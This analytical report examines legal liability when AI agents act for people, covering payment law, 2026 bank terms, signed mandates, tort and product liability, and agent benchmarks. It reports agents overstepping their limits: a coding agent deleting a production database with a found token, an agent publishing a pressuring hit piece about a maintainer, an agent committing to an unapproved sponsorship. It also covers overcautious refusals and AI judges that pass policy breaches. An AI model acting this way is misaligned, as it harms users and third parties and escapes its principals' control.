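In the EU, the Payment Services Directive requires a customer's consent for each payment or series of payments, given in the form the customer and the bank have agreed. If the customer reports an unauthorised payment, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. The UK has similar rules. The customer has up to 13 months to report the payment and can usually lose no more than €50 in the EU or £35 in the UK.

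Under the European rules, customers can be liable for the full amount of a disputed payment if they acted fraudulently, or if they intentionally or through gross negligence broke the rules on protecting passwords. A bank could argue that giving a password to an agent was grossly negligent. Unlike Regulation E, the European rules do not automatically make customers liable for payments by anyone they have given access to, so the bank would have to prove gross negligence. A record that someone used the right password does not necessarily prove that the customer authorised the payment.

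The result also depends on how the agent connects to the account. The directive lets licensed companies initiate payments from a customer's bank account with the customer's explicit consent, and a bank may refuse them access only for objectively justified reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent use. If one of these companies initiates an unauthorised payment, the bank refunds the customer first and then recovers the money from the company if it was responsible. If the agent's provider held this licence, Dana would therefore not have to work out which company was at fault before getting her money back.

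Under another European rule, a customer can ask for a refund within eight weeks if the seller initiated the payment, the customer did not approve an exact amount, and the charge was more than the customer could reasonably have expected. This might help Dana if her agent had stored her card with a seller who later charged €900, but it would not help if the agent had approved €900 at the checkout and that approval counted as hers.

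Since October 2024, British banks have also had to reimburse most consumers, up to £85,000, who are tricked into sending a bank transfer to a fraudster. The rule applies when a fraudster deceives or manipulates the consumer, so it is unclear whether it covers a fraudster who deceives only the agent. It does not cover an agent that spends too much when no fraud is involved.

### The terms US banks adopted in 2026

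In October 2026, several large US banks began restricting outside agents. As Albu reported in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (2026), Citi said it did not let agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions, though customers could still share read-only information through certain services. JPMorgan Chase also said it would block agents from client accounts.

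In November, Citi (2026) added a section on third-party AI agents to its online user agreement. If a customer shares a login with an agent or otherwise lets it into an account, Citi will treat everything the agent does as authorised by the customer. Citi will do the same if the login leaks and someone else uses it. Customers are responsible when an agent misreads instructions or exceeds its authority, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law". Citi also says it has no duty to investigate whether the agent had authority, even if the agent's actions contradict the customer's instructions.

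Citi does not apply these terms to AI tools it provides through its own website and app. Citi has a good reason to treat those tools differently, since it can test and control them. But this also gives customers a reason to choose Citi's agent over a competitor's, even if the competitor's is better.

PNC and Citizens took a similar position the same week. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026), a blog post that relies on reporting by TechCrunch, says that PNC changed its terms and Citizens emailed customers a warning, but it does not quote either bank's wording. PNC's *Zelle Terms of Use* already prohibited customers from giving their login to a third party to send money through Zelle, a payment service, except where legally authorised, such as under a guardianship or power of attorney.

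Wells Fargo followed on 24 November. Its *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) tells customers that the bank may treat requests from an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. Faisal (2026), in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, quotes the agreement as saying that customers use agents "AT YOUR OWN RISK".

#### Whether the terms change anyone's rights

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act invalidates contract terms that waive the rights it gives consumers, so Citi's terms matter less than they appear to. When a customer gives an agent a login and the agent overspends, Regulation E probably already makes the customer liable. When thieves use a login they stole from the agent's provider, the transfer is probably unauthorised, and Citi's agreement cannot change that. The bank also cannot refuse to investigate an error that a consumer properly reports.

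Still, a customer who reads in the terms that the bank will treat every payment as authorised may not report a theft within two business days, or at all. Those who do pursue a claim may also find it hard to get a public ruling. PNC's *Account Agreement for Personal Checking, Savings and Money Market Accounts* (2025) includes an arbitration provision, and arbitrators' decisions generally do not bind later courts.

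#### The banks' reasons

Bank of America said it was limiting agents until it had worked out who was liable for the payments they authorised. According to Albu, the bank wants a human to approve money leaving an account, and is working with agent providers to make sure customers can trace money an agent has moved. Citi said it wanted to protect accounts and information. Revell reported in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (2026) that a group of global banks had warned in September that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security.

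These concerns are reasonable, especially because some payments are almost impossible to recover. Under Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement*, for example, customers can send up to $50,000 in a single instant bill payment. The money typically arrives within seconds, and the customer cannot cancel the payment. The recipient does not have to return the money, even if it went to the wrong company.

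Banks also have a commercial interest in keeping agents out. According to Albu, lenders told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. That would help customers but deprive banks of a cheap source of funding. Requiring human approval would deal with most of the security risk while still letting customers move savings to better accounts, so it is easier to defend than a complete ban.

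#### Consumer groups and regulators

Months before the new terms, the National Consumer Law Center had argued that consumer protection law applies whatever technology a company uses. It urged Congress to watch how the law is applied to AI agents and to reject exemptions that would shift the cost of misconduct to its victims. It also criticised automated fraud detection, which can freeze an innocent customer's account. An agent that logs in at odd hours or moves money in unfamiliar ways could plausibly trigger a freeze even when it is doing what the customer wants.

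*Tell Big Banks*, a petition on the campaign site Civic Shout, responds more directly to the banks and calls updated terms and temporary blocks inadequate. It asks banks to require customers' explicit approval before agents move money, let customers revoke an agent's access immediately, and investigate unauthorised payments promptly. Banks already have to investigate promptly when a transfer is covered by Regulation E.

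California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers who use agents, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). Federal banking agencies, by contrast, had spent the year placing agentic AI outside their guidance, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction, Pape reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026).

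### Signed payment mandates

Much of the difficulty arises because the bank may see what an agent spent but not what the customer asked for. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes a panel discussion at a payments conference in November about how banks could verify what shoppers had delegated to software.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in September 2025, records the user's approval in a *mandate*, a cryptographically signed digital document. A device signs the mandate with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key signed it and that nobody has changed it since.

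In AP2's original design, the process depends on whether the user is present:

- If Dana is present, the agent puts together a purchase and the seller confirms the items and price. Dana sees the final purchase on her device and signs a mandate for exactly that.
- If Dana is away, she signs a mandate in advance that describes what she wants and sets conditions, such as a maximum price of $200 and an expiry date. The agent can then buy something that meets those conditions without asking her again.

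A separate mandate tells the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

If Dana had signed a mandate with a $200 limit, software that checked it could refuse the $900 payment. If the payment went through anyway, Dana would have strong evidence that she had not approved it, and the bank could no longer say that it had no way to see her limit. A mandate would also protect an honest seller if Dana had signed for $900 and later changed her mind.

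Other systems build the limit into the means of payment. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe released in September 2025, can give a seller a payment token that works only for that seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time. The token can stop an excessive charge, but it gives less information about what the user wanted to buy.

#### What a signature cannot prove

A valid signature proves that a particular key signed a particular document, but not that Dana was holding the phone or that she read the document before approving it. If the agent drafted a mandate with a $1,000 limit and she tapped "approve" without noticing the limit, the record would support the bank. Approval fatigue could make mandates worse for users than having no record, because each careless tap would leave convincing evidence against them.

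A mandate also doesn't make a vague instruction clear. If Dana signs a mandate for "a reliable washing machine under $200" and the agent buys one that breaks within a week, the price is within the limit, but people can disagree about whether the machine is what she asked for. The mandate also doesn't show whether a commission paid by the seller to the agent's provider influenced the choice.

The signature also does not determine who pays. Regulation E does not mention mandates, so if the customer had also given the agent a login, a bank or court would still have to decide whether a payment outside the signed limits was unauthorised. Lawmakers or card networks could settle this with a rule that customers are not liable for payments that exceed a limit the bank or seller could have checked. That would give banks and sellers a reason to check mandates and customers a reason to set limits.

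A mandate signed by Dana does not record whether Lee agreed. If they share a bank account, either of them can usually authorise payments from it, so Lee would have little chance of reversing a payment Dana approved.

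## Who pays when an agent causes harm

Payment rules give customers a refund procedure with fixed deadlines, but only for money that left an account. If Lee goes to hospital uninsured after Dana's agent cancels the family plan, no bank will refund the bill. Lee would have to show that someone is liable for it, usually under tort law, which makes people pay for harm they wrongfully cause.

A right to notice can save Lee's cover before it ends, but a claim for damages is possible only after a loss. The claimant generally has to prove the loss, show what caused it and give a legal reason why the defendant should pay. Many people harmed by agents would be unable to prove a loss. Matt Robb's buyer, for example, could hardly sue over a wasted trip.

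Liability applies to private companies and individuals, whom constitutional due process does not bind, and it doesn't require proof that the agent made a "decision". A claimant can use a lawsuit to obtain logs that a support desk would refuse to release. A company that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes also has a reason to prevent them, including those that affect people who would never think to ask for a review. Liability is therefore most useful for large, measurable losses that a warning did not or could not prevent. Notice and review work better when the loss is hard to price, or when the person needs back what they lost rather than money.

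### A business and its own chatbot

When a business's own system causes the harm, the business is the natural defendant. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a decision of a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, describes such a case. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that stated the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduced fare within a week. The airline refused, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

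To succeed in a claim of negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, made an untrue or misleading statement, and was careless in making it, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Rivers found that Moffatt had proved all of this. The airline owed a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer. Rivers found it careless because it could not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. The chatbot was part of that website, so it did not matter that the information came from the chatbot rather than an ordinary page. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees, about 15 months after the flights.

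A business would find it even harder to deny responsibility for an agent that cancels a booking than for a chatbot that describes a refund policy. But a small-claims decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada weakened its defence by relying on contract terms that it never submitted. A better-prepared company might submit terms that limit its liability.

The reliance requirement is a greater obstacle for third parties. Moffatt bought tickets because of what the chatbot wrote, but Lee did nothing in response to the insurer's agent, so Lee would need another ground for a claim, such as breach of the insurance contract if Lee is a party to it.

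### Vendors that screen applicants for employers

Many businesses rent their software, and a person harmed by it may want to sue the company that built it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday. Every application failed, often within minutes. Mobley sued Workday in February 2023 and named no employer as a defendant (Chang, *Algorithm as Agent*, 2026).

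Mobley relied on the wording of the federal discrimination statutes, which cover employers and "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was such an agent. She reasoned that its software took part in the decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than merely applying employers' criteria "in a rote way." She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those for disparate impact, in which a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group. Disparate impact claims suit software well because the applicant does not have to prove a motive.

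Agency law requires a representative to act under the principal's control. This requirement is awkward to apply to Workday because employers cannot see how its software ranks people. Chang answers that the right to control is enough, even if the principal rarely uses it. An employer can reconfigure or disable the software's features, audit their output, override a rejection or end the contract. The rule would not cover a vendor that only stores applications without scoring them. This is a reasonable way to separate tools from participants, and a recruitment agent that rejects people on its own would clearly be a participant.

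Judge Lin extended the theory to California law on 22 June 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday can be liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are. The California statute can also protect applicants who live outside the state, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there.

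No court has yet found that the software discriminated. In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for older applicants to join an age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday asked the court on 10 November to break up that group and to refuse class treatment of the other claims, which could cover millions of people. Workday argues that its customers made the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of the 15,000. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

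Workday's second argument shows how much a damages claim can depend on whether applicants are told about the software's role. A rejected applicant usually can't tell whether software ranked the application, a recruiter read it, or nobody read it. If employers had to disclose the software's role after each rejection, as Colorado will require, applicants would know whether they had a claim before joining a lawsuit.

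This route is mostly limited to employment and other fields with similar statutes. Dana is not an employer, and Lee did not lose cover because of race, age or disability, so the provider of Dana's agent would not be liable under these laws.

### Negligence

Anyone involved can be liable for negligence, including the provider, the insurer and Dana herself. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person or company would have taken, and thereby caused a kind of loss that the law compensates.

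American courts sometimes judge reasonable care by comparing costs. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), where a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank with nobody on board, Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is negligent for skipping a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of that harm. In the earlier due process example about insurance, a confirmation step cost $2 per cancellation and prevented an average of $45 in losses, so a provider that left it out would be negligent under Hand's test.

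Liability also gives the provider a financial reason to include the step, provided enough of the people harmed recover their losses. If all of them do, the provider gets the full $45 saving. If only one in 30 does, the expected saving falls to $1.50 and the provider is better off without the step. The break-even point is about one in 22, leaving aside legal fees and damage to the provider's reputation. Few people sue over modest losses, and those who don't know an agent was involved are even less likely to.

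Negligence has another gap. A provider that took every reasonable precaution would owe nothing to households that still lost their cover by mistake.

Agents also make it harder to prove that harm was foreseeable, which negligence generally requires. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, notes that a developer cannot predict which false statement a model will produce, and a user cannot predict which steps an agent will take. Anat Lior, a legal scholar, has argued that courts should ask only whether the general kind of failure was foreseeable. Under that test, a provider could foresee that an agent might misread a vague instruction. Yao accepts that this establishes a duty to take care, but objects that it does not show how to divide the blame among several parties.

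For Lee, the type of loss may be a bigger problem. Many US courts don't compensate strangers for purely financial losses caused by carelessness, partly because one mistake could lead to an unlimited number of claims. An uninsured hospital bill is a financial loss. If Lee had postponed treatment and become seriously ill, the physical harm would support a stronger claim, though the provider would argue that too many events lay between its software and the illness.

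### Vicarious liability

An employer generally has to pay for torts that its employees commit at work, even if the employer was careful. The claimant must show that the worker committed a tort, was an employee and was acting within the scope of the job. If the same rule applied to software, Lee would not have to prove that Dana or the insurer did anything wrong.

But this liability depends on a wrong by the worker, and software cannot legally commit one. Mukherjee and Chang compare harm by an agent to harm by an animal, for which the injured person sues the owner. They also describe how Roman masters could give an enslaved person a fund to manage, called a *peculium*. A creditor could recover the full debt from the master if the master had ordered the transaction, but otherwise only up to the value of the fund. A modern version could limit a user's liability to the money the agent was given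 to manage. That would make the risk predictable for Dana, but if the agent injured someone, a household agent's monthly budget would cover very little of the hospital treatment.

Yao argues that a user often resembles someone who hires an independent contractor. The client sets the goal, the contractor chooses the method, and the client is generally not liable for the contractor's torts. By the same reasoning, Dana would not be liable for a harmful method she didn't choose or approve. The injured person can sue a human contractor but not an AI agent, so Yao would make the developer or deployer pay for giving the agent dangerous powers without limits.

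Yao compares an agent that abandons the user's goal and pursues another to an employee on a "frolic", the legal term for leaving one's work for private purposes. An employer is not liable for what an employee does on a frolic. The comparison gives a good reason to excuse the user, but no reason to hold the developer liable, since nobody holds an employee's former teachers liable for a frolic. Yao has to base the developer's liability on product liability law instead.

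### Product liability

Under product liability, a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defective product even if it was careful. The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

The claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer does not comply. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. These rules would help someone in Lee's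 position because the provider holds the record of what the agent did.

The directive is much less helpful for the losses that personal agents tend to cause. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction of data not used for professional purposes. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination are not enough on their own, so the loss of Lee's cover would not qualify, nor would the disclosure of Robb's address. A claim over an agent erasing Dana's family photographs would be stronger. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

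In the United States, the leading summary of product liability law describes a product mainly as a tangible object, so claimants first have to argue that software counts as one. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida partly accepted that argument in a suit by a mother whose son had died by suicide after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. American product liability also generally excludes purely financial loss, so Lee would face much the same obstacle as in Europe.

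### Statutes against blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that since 1 October Connecticut has similarly barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

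The only defense AB 316 rules out is that the AI acted alone. A defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that another person was at fault. The statute doesn't give Lee a claim, so Lee would still have to establish one on other grounds. The tribunal in Moffatt's case rejected a similar defense without needing a statute. AB 316 also applies to people who use AI, so Dana could not rely on this defense if Lee sued her in California.

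### Proposals for judging an agent's conduct

#### Objective standards

Many legal rules depend on what someone knew or intended, which is a problem when software caused the harm. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose judging AI agents by objective standards. A court would ask whether the agent's conduct met the legal standard of care for the task and, if it did not, hold the people and companies behind the agent responsible. A business should not be able to lower its duty of care by replacing an employee with software.

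Under this test, a court would compare what Dana's insurer did with what a careful employee would have done with a request that left a named person uninsured. Many careful employees would have checked whether the customer understood this. Courts know the test and can apply it without examining a model. But it shows only that the conduct fell short, not whether the user, the provider or the deployer should pay.

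*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) finds a similar gap in criminal law when an agent commits a crime while carrying out a lawful instruction. The user did not intend the crime, and the agent has no mind that could be guilty. Krook proposes holding users strictly liable for commonly known risks. That would be harsh on someone like Dana, who may know that agents make mistakes but can do little to prevent a particular one.

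#### The Reasonable Agent Standard

Yao proposes a standard of care for developers, based on features that a court can look for in the product. It has four parts:

- **Confirmation:** before an action that is irreversible, financially or legally important, or affects a third party, the agent describes the action and obtains approval.
- **Transparency:** the agent shows its sources and its uncertainty when someone might rely on its advice.
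- **Checks during the work:** the system periodically verifies that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal.
- **Records:** the developer or deployer keeps logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. If logs are missing, a court can treat that as evidence against whoever controlled them.

A court would divide the blame by examining the harmful step in the log. It would ask whether the user had set a goal, whether a chain of smaller steps connected that goal to the harm, whether the agent had permission to take the harmful step, and whether it crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation.

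Yao tests this on a case reported by the *New York Times*. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. When he told the organisers he could not pay, they threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. The sponsorship was a means to the goal he had set, but he never approved it. Yao would consider holding the developer or deployer liable if the agent had no spending cap or confirmation step, and would reduce Heyneman's claim if he had knowingly given the agent general power to make contracts.

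Dana's case would have much the same result. She set the goal, the cancellation was connected to it, and the agent cancelled a third party's insurance without asking, so Lee would have a good argument that the product was defective. But the user gives the confirmation that the standard requires. If Dana had tapped "approve" without reading, the provider could say that it had met its duty, and Lee would have lost the insurance and the strongest argument for compensation. Yao acknowledges that users may get used to such prompts and that nobody has tested the standard against court outcomes.

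#### Operational Agency

Mukherjee and Chang's framework, Operational Agency, uses three observable features of an AI system as evidence. How the system pursues goals is a proxy for intent, its ability to predict consequences is a proxy for foresight, and its safety design is a proxy for the care people took. A graph then maps how the developer, deployer, user and any other AI systems contributed to the harm.

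To show why this is needed, they describe a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several other agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. The user did not ask for copying, the developer can say that its product has many lawful uses, and nobody can sue the software. The graph is meant to trace the copying back to human choices, such as a decision to let an agent create others without supervision.

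The proxy for care is the most useful of the three, because engineers choose safety features and a court can compare them with the alternatives. The proxy for intent needs more caution, because an agent's relentless search for savings shows what its developer trained it to do but doesn't show that Dana wanted Lee to lose insurance.

#### Agents that refuse unlawful acts

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), propose designing agents to refuse illegal actions even when a user orders them. The law would treat agents as having duties, without giving them rights or making them legal persons. Such refusals could prevent some harm that compensation would only partly repair, and would make it harder for people to use software for acts that a human assistant would refuse.

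Some laws are clear enough for an agent to apply. In the Californian divorce example, an agent could decline to cancel a spouse's health insurance until it had seen the spouse's written consent or a court's permission. Other laws depend on disputed facts or judgement, and an overcautious agent would refuse things its user had a right to do. Outside a divorce, Dana may well be entitled to drop Lee from the plan, in which case an agent that obeyed every law could still do it.

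### The deletion of PocketOS's database

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one its customers depended on. The company's founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

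The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but Railway didn't limit tokens to particular tasks, so this one also allowed deletions. One command, with no confirmation step, erased the database and the backups that Railway kept on the same volume in nine seconds. The newest backup that Crane could restore was three months old.

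The next day, a Saturday, drivers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. Neither the companies nor the drivers, who were the companies' customers, had instructed the agent.

PocketOS could try to sue Cursor's maker, Railway or Anthropic. According to Crane, the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked, but nothing enforced them. The lack of enforcement would count against Cursor under the Reasonable Agent Standard, which calls for a confirmation step that the software cannot skip. It would also matter under Operational Agency, because a written instruction to a model is a weak safeguard against an action that nobody can undo.

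The best evidence of negligence is against Railway, whose website already gave people 48 hours to reverse a deletion, while a deletion through its programming interface took effect immediately. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* quotes Railway's announcement that it had extended the 48-hour period to the interface. Railway would find it hard to argue under Hand's test that this precaution was too burdensome, since it already had the precaution and could extend it within days. Railway could answer that PocketOS left a powerful token where an agent could find it and kept no recent backup elsewhere. A court might divide the loss between them, unless Railway's contract limited what PocketOS could claim.

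The rental companies would have had a harder time recovering their losses. Their contracts were with PocketOS, a small business that might not have been able to pay them all. Claims against Cursor or Railway would have been for financial losses suffered by companies that had no contract with either. The new EU directive would not have helped, because it compensates only individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes.

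Damages could not have helped a rental clerk find out which car a waiting driver had booked. The companies needed the data itself, and they got it back, according to statements from both Crane and Railway that Leib (2026) reported on 30 April in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Damages could still have paid for the lost weekend and the repair work. But a 48-hour delay would have protected everyone, including the drivers, without anyone having to prove fault.

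### The attack on a volunteer maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an account named crabby-rathbun proposed a small performance improvement. Willison (2026), an independent developer who wrote about the case that week, judged the proposal clearly AI-generated. Shambaugh closed it, and the account replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes the post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code.

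The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. According to Yao, the operator reportedly let the agent find bugs, propose fixes, respond to other developers and write a blog. The operator gave it few instructions and did not read the post before it appeared.

The obvious claim is defamation, which would require Shambaugh to show that the post made false statements of fact about him and that whoever was responsible was at fault. Much of the accusation of prejudice may count as opinion, which American law protects. As a private person, he would have to prove at least negligence. If a court considered him a public figure in this dispute, he would have to prove that the defendant knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. An operator who had not read the post could deny knowing anything about it.

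Ayres and Balkin's objective test would prevent the operator from benefiting from that ignorance. A court would ask whether a reasonable person would let software publish claims about named people without reading them first, and a reasonable person fairly clearly would not. Yao would also consider holding the developer liable if the system allowed such posts without a review step. But the agent appears to have run on OpenClaw, software that people install and operate themselves, so Shambaugh might have found no company that controlled the agent, kept its logs or had money to pay him.

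Even a successful claim might have brought him little. He was a volunteer, and he would have struggled to put a monetary value on the harm to his reputation. He would also have needed a court's help to identify the operator before suing. A quick way to have the agent stopped and the post corrected or removed would probably have helped him more than damages two years later.

A second incident shows how much easier it is to get redress from an identifiable publisher. The news site Ars Technica covered the dispute and quoted Shambaugh as saying several sentences he had never written. He pointed this out on his blog and asked for a correction and an explanation. The site then admitted in a statement that AI had fabricated the quotes. He did not have to sue anyone or prove a loss, because he knew whom to ask and the site could correct the article.

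## What agent evaluations measure about the people affected

A court applying Learned Hand's test has to estimate how often an agent makes a particular mistake and how much a precaution would help. The second *Mathews* factor depends on similar estimates. Most published figures on AI agents come from benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for comparing systems. A benchmark score is usually the share of tasks an agent completed. Lee would need a more specific figure, such as how often agents told to save money end someone else's insurance.

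### How researchers test an agent

Researchers often test an agent inside a simulated business. They build a database of customers and orders, give the agent tools to read and change it, and have a second AI model play a customer with a request. When the conversation ends, software compares the database with the state it should be in.

Sierra, which makes customer-service agents, launched the best-known test of this kind, tau-bench, in June 2024. The test covers an airline and an online shop, each with a written policy that the agent must follow. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents, lists 500 simulated customers for each business, 1,000 orders at the shop and 2,000 reservations at the airline. Six of the airline's 13 tools can change data.

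In one airline task, the customer wants to cancel a basic economy booking made more than 24 hours earlier without travel insurance. The policy forbids this, so the agent should leave the database unchanged. *τ²-Bench*, a results page from OpenRouter, a company that routes requests to AI models, describes two runs of this task by GPT-4o mini. The agent cited the 24-hour rule and refused in one run, but in the other it cancelled the booking and promised a $208 refund.

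Some tasks also require the agent to give the customer information. In another run on the same page, the agent correctly moved five bookings from business class to economy, but told the customer that this saved $14,965 when it actually saved $23,553. It received no credit because the grading is all or nothing. The forbidden cancellation also scored zero, although that customer got what they asked for and the airline bore the cost. The score therefore measures whether the agent follows the airline's policy, so an agent that applied an unfair policy perfectly would get full marks.

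Later versions are harder. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added a telecom company where the customer also has to do things. Agents did much worse when they had to guide a customer than when they worked alone. Sierra released a third version on 18 March 2026, with phone calls and a bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents. To handle a disputed payment, the agent may have to find the right rule, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order. According to Sierra's announcement, *𝜏³-Bench*, the best model at the time completed about 25 percent of the banking tasks, and 40 percent when it received the documents it needed.

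The answer keys can also be wrong. Princeton University's *Benchmark* reports known faults in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks. In some, the key required the agent to cancel flights that the policy did not allow it to, so an agent that correctly refused would fail. The highest completion rate was 58.8 percent on all 50 tasks and 83.1 percent on the 26 sound ones.

Three newer tests cover other kinds of work. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Cao, 2026) uses 555 tasks with customer records from nine fields of business. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, banking support and consulting. ShellBench gives agents short requests and a realistic clutter of emails, receipts and spreadsheets, which makes it the closest of the three to what a household agent does. Agents running on the leading models fail to complete four in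 ten ShellBench tasks on average, according to *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

| Test | Reported by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Airline service, second version (November 2026) | OpenRouter | 80.0% for the best model |
| Airline service, 26 sound tasks | Princeton University | 83.1% for the best agent |
| Bank with 698 documents (March 2026) | Sierra | About 25% for the best model |
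| Customer records (October 2026) | Cao | 64.3% to 83.6% across 16 systems |
| Business workflows, one attempt | Li and colleagues | 66.5% for the best model |
| Everyday tasks (November 2026) | Rubio-Licht | About 60% on average for leading models |

OpenRouter's figure is weak evidence about the newest models, because the company uses the test to compare the firms that host models, and the leading model, GPT-5.1, is about a year old. The banking figure dates from March, and stronger models have come out since.

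### Succeeding every time

GPT-4o mini gave opposite answers to the same cancellation request, so a single run does not show how an agent will treat the next customer. To measure consistency, Tau-bench introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls the benchmark well suited to reliability testing, partly because errors can accumulate over its long conversations.

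Suppose an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times. There are C(n,k) ways to choose k of those attempts, and C(c,k) of them contain only successes. The estimate for the task is therefore:

pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k)

Researchers calculate pass^k for each task and average the results. If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts at a task, its success rate is 0.75. There are 28 possible pairs of attempts, and both succeed in 15 of them, so pass^2 is 15/28, or 0.54. For k = 4, it falls to 15/70, or 0.21.

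An affected person has good reason to care more about this number than about average success. If an agent reviews Dana's bills every month and has an independent 95 percent chance of handling them properly each time, it has a 54 percent chance of going a year without a mistake. Eleven good months do not make up for one in which it cancels Lee's cover. The average matters more to a company, which can set the cost of its mistakes against the savings from thousands of other customers.

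Some researchers instead report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. This measure suits a programmer who can generate 20 versions of a program and keep the one that works, but it is misleading for actions in the world, because the failed attempts also have effects. One model that Li and colleagues tested, Qwen3.8-27B, completed 89 percent of tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but only 11 percent every time.

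The best model in that study, Claude Opus 5, completed 66.5 percent of tasks on an average attempt and 47.5 percent in all 20 attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have completed almost none of them 20 times in a row, since 0.665 multiplied by itself 20 times is about 0.0003. Its failures must therefore be concentrated in certain tasks. Customers who need one of those tasks can expect the agent to fail repeatedly, while others can rely on it almost completely, and neither group could learn this from the average.

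A high consistency score can also reflect repeated failure. In Princeton University's results on the 26 sound airline tasks, one agent completed 78.5 percent and scored 0.50 for consistency of outcome. Another completed only 32.1 percent but scored 0.69, presumably because it tended to fail the same tasks each time. A person who needed one of those tasks done would gain nothing from trying again.

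### Errors that an AI judge misses

Businesses have no answer key for conversations with real customers, so many have another AI model read each transcript and judge whether the agent acted correctly. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested this practice on 2,160 simulated airline and retail conversations. The judge reached the same verdict on a second reading 98.2 percent of the time, but its verdicts matched the answer key in only 56.2 percent of cases.

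Two people labelled 120 of the conversations by hand and confirmed 11 in which the agent had changed data when the policy forbade any change. The AI judge passed at least 10 of the 11. A judge running on a stronger model passed six. When the stronger judge also received the policy, it flagged all 11, but it also marked as failures most of the conversations in which the agent had acted correctly.

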